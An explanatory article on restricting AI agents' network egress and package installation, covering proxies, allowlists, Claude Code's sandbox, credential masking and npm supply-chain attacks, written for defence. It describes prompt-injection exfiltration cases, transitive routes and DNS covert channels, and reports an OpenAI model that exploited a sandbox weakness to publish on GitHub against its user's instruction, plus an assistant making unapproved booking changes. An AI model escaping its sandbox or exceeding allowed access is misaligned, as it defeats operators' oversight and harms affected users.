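# Restricting an AI agent from installing software or reaching new servers on its own

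## What egress control is and why agents are placed under it

Egress control is a set of rules about which network connections may leave a computing environment and what they may carry. Security teams applied such rules to ordinary servers long before AI agents existed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces an entry on preventing exfiltration from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. Exfiltration means moving data out of an environment without authorisation, and the entry covers both intentional and unintentional leaks.

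An agent here is a language model connected to tools, including the ability to run code, that works through a task over many steps. Developers usually run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Egress control is the part of the sandbox that limits network access. Something outside the agent has to enforce it, because an agent that runs code can change any setting it has access to, and instructing it to stay offline does not block the connection.

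Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, initially had no network access. The *Codex system card* lists this restriction as a safeguard against users with harmful aims, the model's own coding mistakes and planted instructions. OpenAI added internet access in June 2025 but left it off by default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time of "complex tradeoffs", a remark that software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Codex agent internet access*.

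### The connections in one ordinary task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, install a library that the fix needs, and run the tests. The agent fetches the code and reads the bug report from a hosting site such as GitHub. It may look up the library's documentation on the web. To install the library, it contacts a package registry, a public store of software components such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Most libraries depend on other libraries, so one install command can trigger many downloads, and some packages run their own code during installation. The tests may then fetch sample data or a pre-trained model. Finally, the agent sends its fix back to the hosting site. The agent's software also calls the model provider's servers at every step, unless the language model runs on the same machine.

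Nearly all of these connections begin with a DNS lookup, which turns a domain name such as pypi.org into a network address. An operator can control them by routing the traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections on the agent's behalf and can refuse, log or alter them. The proxy uses an allowlist of permitted destinations and, under default deny, refuses connections to any others.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a working proxy of this sort. Each sandbox has an ordered list of rules, which can depend on the site, the path within the site and the HTTP method (such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data). The proxy checks a request against these rules first, then against presets for common registries, and denies it if nothing matches. It inspects requests inside the encrypted connection, so it can allow one part of a site and block another.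 For instance, the paper's machine-learning environments can download packages from PyPI and pre-trained models from Hugging Face, but not Hugging Face datasets.

The rules can also change during a task. In *Avalon-M1*, the setup phase may run under a looser policy, and the proxy closes every connection opened under that policy before the agent's first command. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar split for Codex tasks in the cloud, where setup scripts have full internet access but the agent then runs with none unless the user enables it. In the bug-fixing example, the library could be installed during setup, but only if somebody knew beforehand that the fix would need it.

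Keeping the list accurate takes work. Large services often change their numerical addresses, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on shared clusters, calls for rules that identify services by name. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which concerns agents in healthcare, gives each role its own list: development agents can reach the model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach messaging services instead. One difficulty it reports is that developers need temporary exceptions for new destinations.

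### How an agent comes to make a harmful connection

One cause is prompt injection, where somebody places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. OpenAI's documentation for Codex gives an example close to the task above. A user asks the agent to fix a reported issue, and the agent runs a command in the report that is disguised as a step for reproducing the bug but sends the latest commit message to a stranger's server. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this weakness exists because the user's request and the contents of the web page end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance that six government agencies issued together, lists web search as one way such text can reach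 an agent.

A harmful connection can also come from a dependency. Strangers wrote the library in the example, and once installed it runs with whatever access the session has. It may be malicious or just faulty, like a crash reporter that sends a password along with the error message. This can happen even if the language model makes no mistake after the installation, and the connection may never appear in the model's context. Rules that cover only the model's own web tools would not apply to it, so OpenAI applies Codex's destination rules to scripts, programs and the further processes that commands start.

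The remaining cause involves no hostile party: an agent may pursue its assigned task by means that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. As in an injection attack, the model put text it had read above its user's instruction, but nobody had planted that text to mislead it.

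In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. A domain allowlist would not have prevented these actions, because the assistant needed access to the booking system to do its job.

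Still, a large advantage of a network boundary is that it does not depend on working out why an agent made a request. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains that most of the effects an agent can have on the outside world ultimately require an outbound request. The survey found only one paper for its network egress control category.

### Why a new server or program differs from one more request

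A single web request passes through the proxy, is logged, and ends when the reply arrives. But a program the agent installs or a server it starts can keep running after the agent moves on to another task, and it may contain code the operator has not reviewed.

A server outside the sandbox has its own network connection, so it can relay traffic to places the agent isn't allowed to reach. The operator's proxy can record that the agent contacted the server, but not what the server then contacts. The server can also keep running after the agent's session ends. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends that operators be ready to revoke credentials, block egress at the proxy and shut down the sandbox in an emergency. None of these steps necessarily shuts down a server that the agent has rented from another company.

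Renting a server has become easy for agents. Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting and network services, announced in April that agents could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a domain and put an application online. A human must accept the terms of service. The payment company Stripe, which designed the scheme with Cloudflare, by default caps an agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider, and the agent never sees the card number. These are sensible precautions about money, but they do less about the other obligations of running a public service in somebody's name, such as answering for what it hosts or whose data it collects. Cloudflare also partly addresses the problem of abandoned servers by offering agents temporary accounts, which it deletes after 60 minutes unless someone claims them.

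CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents when it announced the six-agency guidance. The guidance recommends human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and its examples include network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. But human approval is a weaker check than it sounds. Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code, had 1,053 paid testers work through sessions in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, according to figures that Willison relayed in August 2026. People who click "OK" every few minutes stop reading the prompts, which is a reason to set rules in advance for which servers and programs an agent may add, and to keep human approval for the few requests that fall outside those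 rules.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let prompt injection lead to stolen data: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The attack needs all three. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, and an attacker can't instruct an agent that never receives untrusted text. If the agent can't send anything out, the data stays where it is even when the agent follows the planted instruction.

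For a coding agent, the private data are the source code and any passwords or keys stored nearby, and the untrusted content includes bug reports, documentation and packages. A coding agent can do little without either, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove, as Willison has repeatedly argued. He praised ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting released in June 2026, because it restricts outbound requests by fixed rules instead of relying on a model that an attacker might also manipulate. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still reach the model and spoil its answer. Blocking outbound requests prevents data theft, but an injected instruction could still delete a file or put a flaw into the code.

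Preventing data from leaving is also hard because almost any outbound request can carry it. Codex lets users restrict an agent to the HTTP methods meant for reading, which blocks straightforward uploads, but the agent can still send out a stolen password in the URL of a page it requests.

The alternative is to make the model resist injection, and the evidence for this approach has improved. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which software vets the agent's actions in place of the user. Willison would like independent confirmation. He also doubts that any such mode could catch a package whose instructions include an ordinary-looking setup step that installs a second, malicious package. His doubt seems justified, because the test used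 a fixed set of scenarios and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (the usual 95% bound).

The trifecta describes theft by an outsider, so it has limited use as a general test of safety. The model that published its contest entry sent its own work, without any attacker involved. Even if an operator kept all hostile text away from such an agent, it could still look for a way to reach outside servers.

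### Direct and transitive reach

To judge what an agent could contact, it helps to draw the network as a graph, with an arrow from each machine to every machine it may contact. Take the smallest interesting case:

agent → A → the internet

The agent can directly reach only A, the one entry on its allowlist. If A only answers from files it already stores, and has no flaw that would let the agent take control of it, the agent can reach nothing else. If A forwards requests, the agent can also reach any destination A forwards them to. If the agent can compromise A, it could reach everything A may contact, which here means the internet. A route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service is called a transitive path.

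The same procedure works for a larger network. The operator first lists the services the agent may contact. For each one that forwards requests or that the agent might compromise, the operator adds whatever that service may contact, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The final list is an upper bound on what the agent can reach, which is useful because operators seldom know for certain that a service has no flaws.

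In July 2026, agents made an internal package service at OpenAI send requests on their behalf, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The service had internet access so that it could download software. OpenAI afterwards cut back the connections from its training and testing environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had AI agents attack the remaining services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. An allowlist review could easily miss services like these because they look like routine infrastructure.

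A public website can also have the same role as A. Willison noted in November 2025 that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, shipped with a default allowlist that included a site where anyone can collect and read incoming requests. DNS belongs on the graph too, because lookups may travel on to outside servers and can serve as a covert channel, a means of passing information that was not designed for communication.

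An operator can therefore limit what the agent can reach, without changing the agent's own rules, by cutting A's connection to the internet. If a package service holds stored copies, cannot fetch new ones, and has no other connections, even an agent that takes it over cannot use it to reach other servers. However, someone then has to supply the service with packages.

### What the restrictions cost

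Each destination an operator blocks makes some tasks harder and a few impossible. OpenAI's preset list for Codex has about 70 domains, nearly all of them registries, code hosts and vendors' download sites. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error".

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder coding agents. They ran twelve agents on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy sent all traffic through a default-deny proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Judging by the benchmark's own solutions, 36 tasks needed network resources from a total of 30 domains, nine of which were on the allowlist. The team left off the other 21 to avoid fitting the list to the test.

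Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all twelve agents, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Not all of this was due to egress control. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest policy, removing administrator rights alone lowered success from 72.5% to 66.9%. Adding the network rules, read-only files and remaining privilege limits lowered it only a little further, to 65.1%. The network rules alone made only one task impossible. Every other blocked domain had a permitted equivalent, such as a different channel offering the same statistical packages. These figures come from one benchmark with three runs per task, and they measure how the restrictions affected success and cost, not security.

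The agents rarely gave up when the proxy refused them. Runs with at least one network refusal had 10.5 on average, and the share of runs that stopped early barely changed. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and traced nearly all the added cost to workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt tools from source or found substitute data. Some of this persistence may be due to the experiment's design, since nobody had told the agents that a policy existed and the proxy returned only an error code. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* sends the reason with the refusal, so that a tool fails at once instead of hanging.

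## Claude Code's sandbox: letting commands reach only listed domains

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, with access to the developer's files and command line. Its sandbox limits which files its shell commands can change and which domains they can contact. The sandbox is off by default, and a user can turn it on by typing /sandbox in a session or editing a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows). On native Windows, commands run without it. The component that enforces these limits, Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, is open source, and other companies can build it into their own products.

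### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agent in the earlier example needs to install a library from npm to fix a bug. The user has turned on the sandbox in auto-allow mode, where most sandboxed commands run without a permission prompt. The agent writes an npm install command.

When Claude Code starts that command, the operating system keeps it from connecting directly to the internet. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap puts the command in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the real network. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework blocks every connection by default except the one to the sandbox's proxy.

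The proxy runs on the same computer, outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox as connecting to the proxy through a Unix domain socket, which lets two programs on one machine exchange data without using a network. On Linux, a small relay program called socat carries the traffic. Claude Code also sets environment variables so that npm and similar tools send their requests to the proxy.

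npm then asks the proxy for a connection to registry.npmjs.org. The proxy compares this name with a list of denied domains and a list of allowed ones, which starts empty. If the name is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It makes one further check here and refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine or the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their configuration. If the address passes, the proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted traffic. Because the proxy does the DNS lookup itself, and only after it has accepted the name, a command cannot use lookups of unlisted names to pass data out.

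If the registry is on neither list, the command stays in the sandbox and waits while Claude Code prompts the user. To avoid these prompts, the user can set a strict allowlist, which makes the proxy refuse every unlisted domain. After a refusal, Claude Code names the blocked domain in the command's result, which shows the agent why the installation failed.

Some programs, including most database drivers and plain ssh (a tool for logging in to other machines), ignore the environment variables and try to open their own connections. These connections fail even when the user has allowed the destination, because the sandbox has no direct route out and the variables only redirect programs that follow them. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, the protocol underneath most web connections, cannot leave either.

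The sandbox is strict enough that some tools, such as Docker's command-line tool, don't work inside it. A developer can exempt such a tool, but it then runs with the developer's full access to files and the network. Anthropic recommends keeping exemptions narrow because an agent may be able to edit a script that an exempted tool then runs.

### Why the limits cover child processes and files

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every process that starts inside it, including the child processes that an installation starts, such as install scripts. If the installer has no route to the internet, those processes have none either.

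*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the NVIDIA team that attacks the company's own AI systems, explains why checks within the agent's software cannot do the same job. The software can examine a command before it starts, but it cannot monitor or control any other program the command launches. Attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

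Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules, so the list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. Local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other services, also run outside it and have the user's full access. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* compares this sandbox with containers and virtual machines that enclose all of Claude Code, which put these other parts under the same limits. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, whereas commands in the built-in sandbox share the host's kernel and could escape through a flaw in it.

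The network limits also depend on the limits on files. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. If it could write anywhere, it could add code to a file that another program later runs, and that code would run outside the sandbox with full network access. For the same reason, the sandbox protects certain files inside the project, including Claude Code's own settings. A user cannot exempt any of these files without turning off file isolation altogether.

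Protecting files also depends on the network rules, because the default read permissions are looser than many users may expect. A sandboxed command can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to hide, so each user has to write one. Until they do, the network rules are the main thing stopping a malicious install script from sending a developer's SSH keys to a stranger.

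### What a filter can tell from an address, a name or the full request

Suppose the bug is fixed and the agent wants to propose the change on GitHub. It sends this request:

`POST https://api.github.com/repos/acme/shop/pulls`

Like most web traffic, the request travels under TLS, the encryption behind "https". Anything between the agent and GitHub can read the destination's numerical address and usually the domain name, which the agent's computer sends unencrypted at the start of the connection in a field called SNI. TLS encrypts the method (POST), the path after the domain name, any password and the text of the proposal.

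| Filter | What it can check in this request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A numerical address and a port | Cannot separate sites that share an address |
| Name | api.github.com | Cannot tell reading a page from uploading a file |
| Decrypted request | Method, path, headers and content | Programs must trust the proxy's certificates, and the proxy can read everything |

Address rules are the oldest kind and work for any protocol. They suit private networks and servers with fixed addresses. They are too coarse for the public web because, as the cloud hosting company Vercel, which offers sandboxes for agents, points out, a handful of addresses can serve thousands of domains. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* also warns that a policy with allowed address ranges but no allowed domains leaves DNS open, so code can look up any name and send data out through the lookups.

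Vercel therefore built a firewall that reads the domain name in the TLS handshake at the start of an encrypted connection and passes the rest through unread. This gives much finer control than filtering by address, and it also works for some databases whose connections a web proxy would break. It cannot filter unencrypted web traffic by domain, because that traffic has no TLS handshake. Claude Code's proxy also normally filters by domain name, but it takes the name from the program's request for a connection.

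In both designs, the program inside the sandbox supplies the domain name. Large hosting services run many sites behind the same servers, and Anthropic and Vercel both acknowledge that a request can sometimes reach a different site from the one named. Vercel says that many hosting providers reject such requests, but its own firewall does not block them by default. Where this matters, Vercel suggests allowing narrow, single-purpose domains.

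A proxy that decrypts traffic can allow or block a request based on its contents. When the agent's program connects to GitHub, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of GitHub's, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub. The program would normally reject the proxy's certificate, so the operator has to add the proxy's certificate authority, the key pair that signs these certificates, to those the sandbox trusts, as Anthropic explains in its guide to secure deployment.

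This places a lot of trust in the proxy, which can now read and alter all passwords and source code that pass through it. Anyone who stole its signing key could also impersonate other sites to programs that trust the key. Vercel reduces the exposure by decrypting traffic only for domains whose rules require it. It also gives each sandbox its own certificate authority, which it discards when the sandbox stops (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). A stolen key would then work only against one short-lived sandbox, making it a far less valuable target than the key to an authority that all of a company's computers trust.

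Decrypting requests improves security only if someone writes rules about their contents. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that the proxy can insert credentials, but Anthropic states that it adds no content filtering. Vercel's rules can match requests by method and path, but a request that matches none of them still goes through to the allowed domain. To restrict an agent to one path, the operator must add a final rule that rejects everything else, which would be easy to forget.

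Anthropic learned about the limits of filtering by domain name from its own product Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which the agent needs to function. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside party's report that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an approved domain.

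Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the domain offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Anthropic added a second proxy that inspects traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session's own access token. The proxy also blocks requests asking Anthropic's servers to fetch a page on the agent's behalf, which would have given the agent an indirect route to the rest of the internet.

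General-purpose sites have the same problem. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can make exfiltration possible, since strangers can have accounts there too. An allowlist of this kind works best when most entries are services that, unlike code hosts, accept little data from the agent.

### Giving the agent the use of a key it never holds

The request to GitHub needs an access token, which the agent's commands would ordinarily read from an environment variable. Every other program in the sandbox could then read it too. A thief who copies the token can use it elsewhere and, as Tuttle points out, keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped.

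With credential injection, the proxy adds the token to the request after it has left the sandbox. Claude Code's version, which Anthropic calls masking, works like this for the request above. The user marks the variable GH_TOKEN as masked, names api.github.com as the one place that may receive the real value, puts that domain on the allowlist and turns on decryption at the proxy. Claude Code then gives sandboxed commands a placeholder in place of the token. The agent's command sends its request as usual, and the proxy changes a single header:

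```
Leaving the sandbox:   Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a
Arriving at GitHub:    Authorization: Bearer [the real token]
```

The placeholder's wording here is made up. GitHub checks the real token, creates the proposal and replies. Neither the language model nor the command ever holds the real token. A malicious package that copied every environment variable would get only the placeholder, which GitHub would reject if somebody sent it from another machine. If the user forgets to turn on decryption, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails without exposing the real token.

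If the user doesn't specify where a masked variable may be sent, the proxy inserts its real value in requests to every allowed domain, so a broader allowlist lets more servers receive the secret. Claude Code ignores masking rules that come with a downloaded project, because a hostile project could otherwise use them to send the user's real token to any server its author chose.

Several companies have arrived at similar designs. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host that inserts the real credential, while the agent sees only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a system that lets the program send a request without a credential and attaches one as the request leaves.

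Injection protects the token from theft, but the agent can still use it. If the token allows its holder to delete a repository, an agent misled by planted text can ask GitHub to delete one, and the proxy will attach the token to the request. The operator can limit this by issuing a token with fewer permissions or by having the proxy check requests before attaching the token. Vercel can restrict injection to certain methods and paths. The web version of Claude Code sends all its git traffic (git is the standard tool for exchanging code) through a proxy that checks, for example, whether the agent is pushing to the branch the user chose. The proxy attaches the real token only after the request passes these checks.

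### Asking the user

Claude Code originally required human approval for nearly everything except reading files. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is legitimate, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it is consistent with the test described earlier, in which few testers refused a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue and reports that it appeared within weeks of the launch.

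The sandbox was Anthropic's first remedy. In internal use it cut the number of prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to see 50 a day would see about eight. Anthropic published the figure without details of how it was measured, and it doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Those prompts are somewhat easier to answer, because judging whether an agent should contact a certain domain is simpler than working out what a long shell command will do. However, the domain name alone doesn't show what data the command will send.

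NVIDIA's team argues that agent software should never store a user's approval. A user might approve a site in the morning so that the agent can download a file, and in the afternoon a planted instruction could make the agent send data there under the same approval. NVIDIA calls "allow-once / run-many" inadequate and wants the user to confirm each connection that would otherwise break the rules.

Claude Code does not follow this advice by default. Answering "Yes" to a prompt allows the domain for the rest of the session, and another option saves it for future sessions. Asking every time would bring back approval fatigue. NVIDIA proposes putting routine destinations on a narrow allowlist, so that a person judges only the unusual ones, and having companies keep a list of forbidden destinations that no employee can override. This depends on someone maintaining the allowlist well, which is ongoing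 work for a large development team.

Claude Code's auto mode comes closer on this point. The agent lists the domains a command needs, and a separate AI model reviews them with the command. An approval covers only that command and expires when it ends. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic estimates that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen.

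An earlier approval can also let a command run outside the sandbox when the user didn't intend it to. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and the user normally sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". But if the user already has a rule allowing, say, every command that begins with curl (a common download tool), that rule also approves the retry, and no prompt appears. The strict sandbox mode option turns these retries off.

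Approval cannot stop some attacks even when the user is paying attention, because the user has already agreed to them. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in an authorised exercise, sent an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections work against this kind of attack. Asking the employee to approve the new domain might not help much, since an employee who trusts the sender could well approve it, but a strict allowlist would block the connection regardless.

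Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user answers.

### Defaults, and sandboxes that fail to start

The makers of these products disagree about what a new user should get. Docker, best known for its container software, asks the user to choose when its sandbox first starts. Docker's *Policies* offers three levels:

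- Open allows all outbound traffic that the sandbox's network can carry.
- Balanced refuses connections by default but comes with a list of allowed sites, which covers AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services.
- Locked Down refuses everything, including the AI provider, until the user allows it.

The Balanced level is the practical choice for most coding work, but it has the same weakness as any broad list. Docker warns that allowing a domain like github.com gives access to everything on it, including material uploaded by strangers. Locked Down avoids this, but a cloud-based agent cannot contact its own model until someone adds the provider to the list. At every level, Docker routes web traffic through a proxy on the host and blocks UDP and ICMP, which such a proxy does not handle.

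Vercel's sandbox, by contrast, has unrestricted internet access unless the customer sets a policy. A new sandbox is therefore convenient but has no protection against exfiltration. Customers can tighten the policy while a sandbox is running, for instance after the agent has installed its packages.

GitLab, a platform for hosting and testing code, uses Anthropic's runtime for agents that run on its own servers or its customers'. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists the default destinations: the local machine and its Docker host, the customer's GitLab site, and the service that coordinates the agent. An administrator can add a recommended list of well over a hundred domains with a single setting. GitLab keeps this setting off by default and warns that the extra domains could be used to exfiltrate data. They include general file-storage services where anyone can open an account.

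Claude Code's sandbox, once turned on, starts with no allowed domains. GitLab's security notice *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that early versions of Anthropic's runtime did not properly enforce network limits when a policy allowed no domains. Users who had chosen the strictest policy could therefore have had less protection than those who had allowed one site. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

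If the sandbox can't start because bubblewrap or another required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the agent's commands without it. This lets people keep working, but a developer who turned the sandbox on months ago may not notice that it is missing on a new laptop. Companies can change a setting so that Claude Code does not start in this case. Anthropic also suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to run a few commands that should fail. The agent has to run them because commands that a person types into Claude Code directly usually run outside the sandbox.

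GitLab made a similar choice. If the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the agent runs anyway, with a warning in the job's log and access to any destination the machine can reach. Administrators can require the sandbox so that the job fails instead. But GitLab's check only looks for a program with the runtime's name, and a project that supplies its own software image controls which program that is. GitLab therefore says the requirement cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, it recommends a separate firewall on the machine or cluster running them.

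## Installing packages: invented names, install scripts and controlled registries

An allowlist that includes npm lets an agent install any package on npm. Anyone with an email address can publish to npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). A domain filter therefore does little to control whose code an agent installs.

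### From a package name to running code

When the agent in the bug-fixing example runs npm install with a library's name, npm looks up that exact name in the registry. If the agent gave no version, npm normally takes the latest release. It then checks which other libraries this one needs and which versions are compatible, and repeats this for each of them until the set is complete, a process called dependency resolution. npm downloads every package in the set and unpacks it into the project.

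Some packages come with install scripts, which the installer can run straight away. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Until July 2026, npm by default ran the scripts of every package it installed, including packages that neither the user nor the agent had named. GitHub, which owns npm, calls these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). Python's installer, pip, may similarly run a package's own build code when no ready-built version exists.

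An install script has the same permissions as the command that started it, and it usually runs before the agent has read any of the package's code. Even in a sandbox like Claude Code's, the script can alter the project and contact any domain on the allowlist.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the installation just fails, but an attacker can collect the names that models tend to invent and register malicious packages under them, a practice known as slopsquatting. An agent that then tries to install one of these packages gets the attacker's code.

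*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of widely used packages. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

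Of 2.23 million package names generated by models, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and even the best open model invented 13.6%. When 500 prompts that had produced an invented name were each run ten more times, the same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Names that come back every time are good targets for an attacker.

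Those models date from 2023 and early 2024. In April 2026 Churilov, an independent researcher, ran the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least in this case. The comparison with the older results is loose, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen's team relied heavily on asking the models for them. Small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39% of the package names from a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters were invented.

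Attackers have so far made limited use of these names. Of the 2,282 names invented by the five models Churilov tested, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Each of the five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. A list of these shared names was accidentally public for those six months. The study found no effect on registrations, but it could only have detected a large one.

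Neither study tested agents that look a name up before installing it. A lookup should catch most invented names, but not those an attacker has already registered, because those packages exist.

A more ordinary mistake, choosing a version with a known security flaw, is better documented in real agents. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 53,277 dependency changes that agents made in software projects. Agents chose a vulnerable version in about 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for humans. A patched version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

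### A worm that spread through install scripts

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the npm account behind keyv and cacheable, two families of libraries for storing temporary data, and published altered releases. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the releases contained a preinstall script, which npm runs before the rest of the installation. The malware, ChainDrop, stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more packages.

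The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) reported two days later that over 1,300 package versions were affected, with a combined 2 billion downloads a month. The download figure shows how popular the packages are, and the number of infected machines must be far smaller. The security company StepSecurity (2026) counted 2,212 versions of 444 packages within the first four hours. Two of the infected packages are dependencies of ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript code, so an agent could have installed them without choosing them.

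The agency advised organisations to remove the affected versions, rebuild any machine that had installed them and replace all exposed credentials. SANS warned against replacing credentials first, the usual first step after a theft, because revoking the stolen token triggered the malware's payload. For the longer term, the agency recommended dependency allowlists and package integrity checks.

A version of npm that blocks install scripts by default came out four weeks before the attack. The worm presumably spread through older versions or on machines whose owners had turned the scripts back on.

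### Controls, from the loosest to the strictest

The mildest control is for a person to approve each new package. A reviewer who looks up the package may notice that it has no history or a slightly wrong name. The number of requests should be manageable, since *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 code changes proposed by agents added a new dependency. (This excludes packages that an agent installed while working but didn't keep.) But the reviewer sees only one name, and the installation may bring in dozens of other packages. ChainDrop would have passed review because keyv was well known and had a good reputation.

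Pinning fixes the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, in a lockfile. The lockfile also holds a checksum for each package, a short code computed from its contents, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. A project pinned to an older keyv would not have picked up the infected release. Pinning doesn't help with the first choice of a package, and it doesn't protect a project that pins a malicious version. Operators can't rely on signed records of where a package was built either, since Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found malicious npm packages with valid records in May 2026. Pinned versions also go out of date, and an agent that can edit the lockfile can change the pins, so somebody has to review changes to that file.

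A waiting period makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, which works well against attacks that people discover quickly. In March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of Axios, a popular library for making web requests. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that they were online for about three hours and that the first infection came after 89 seconds. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommends waiting seven days. Default waits are shorter, with pnpm, an alternative to npm, waiting 24 hours and npm offering a delay but leaving it off, as Robert notes in a blog post. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits three days, but GitHub exempts security fixes so that critical ones aren't delayed.

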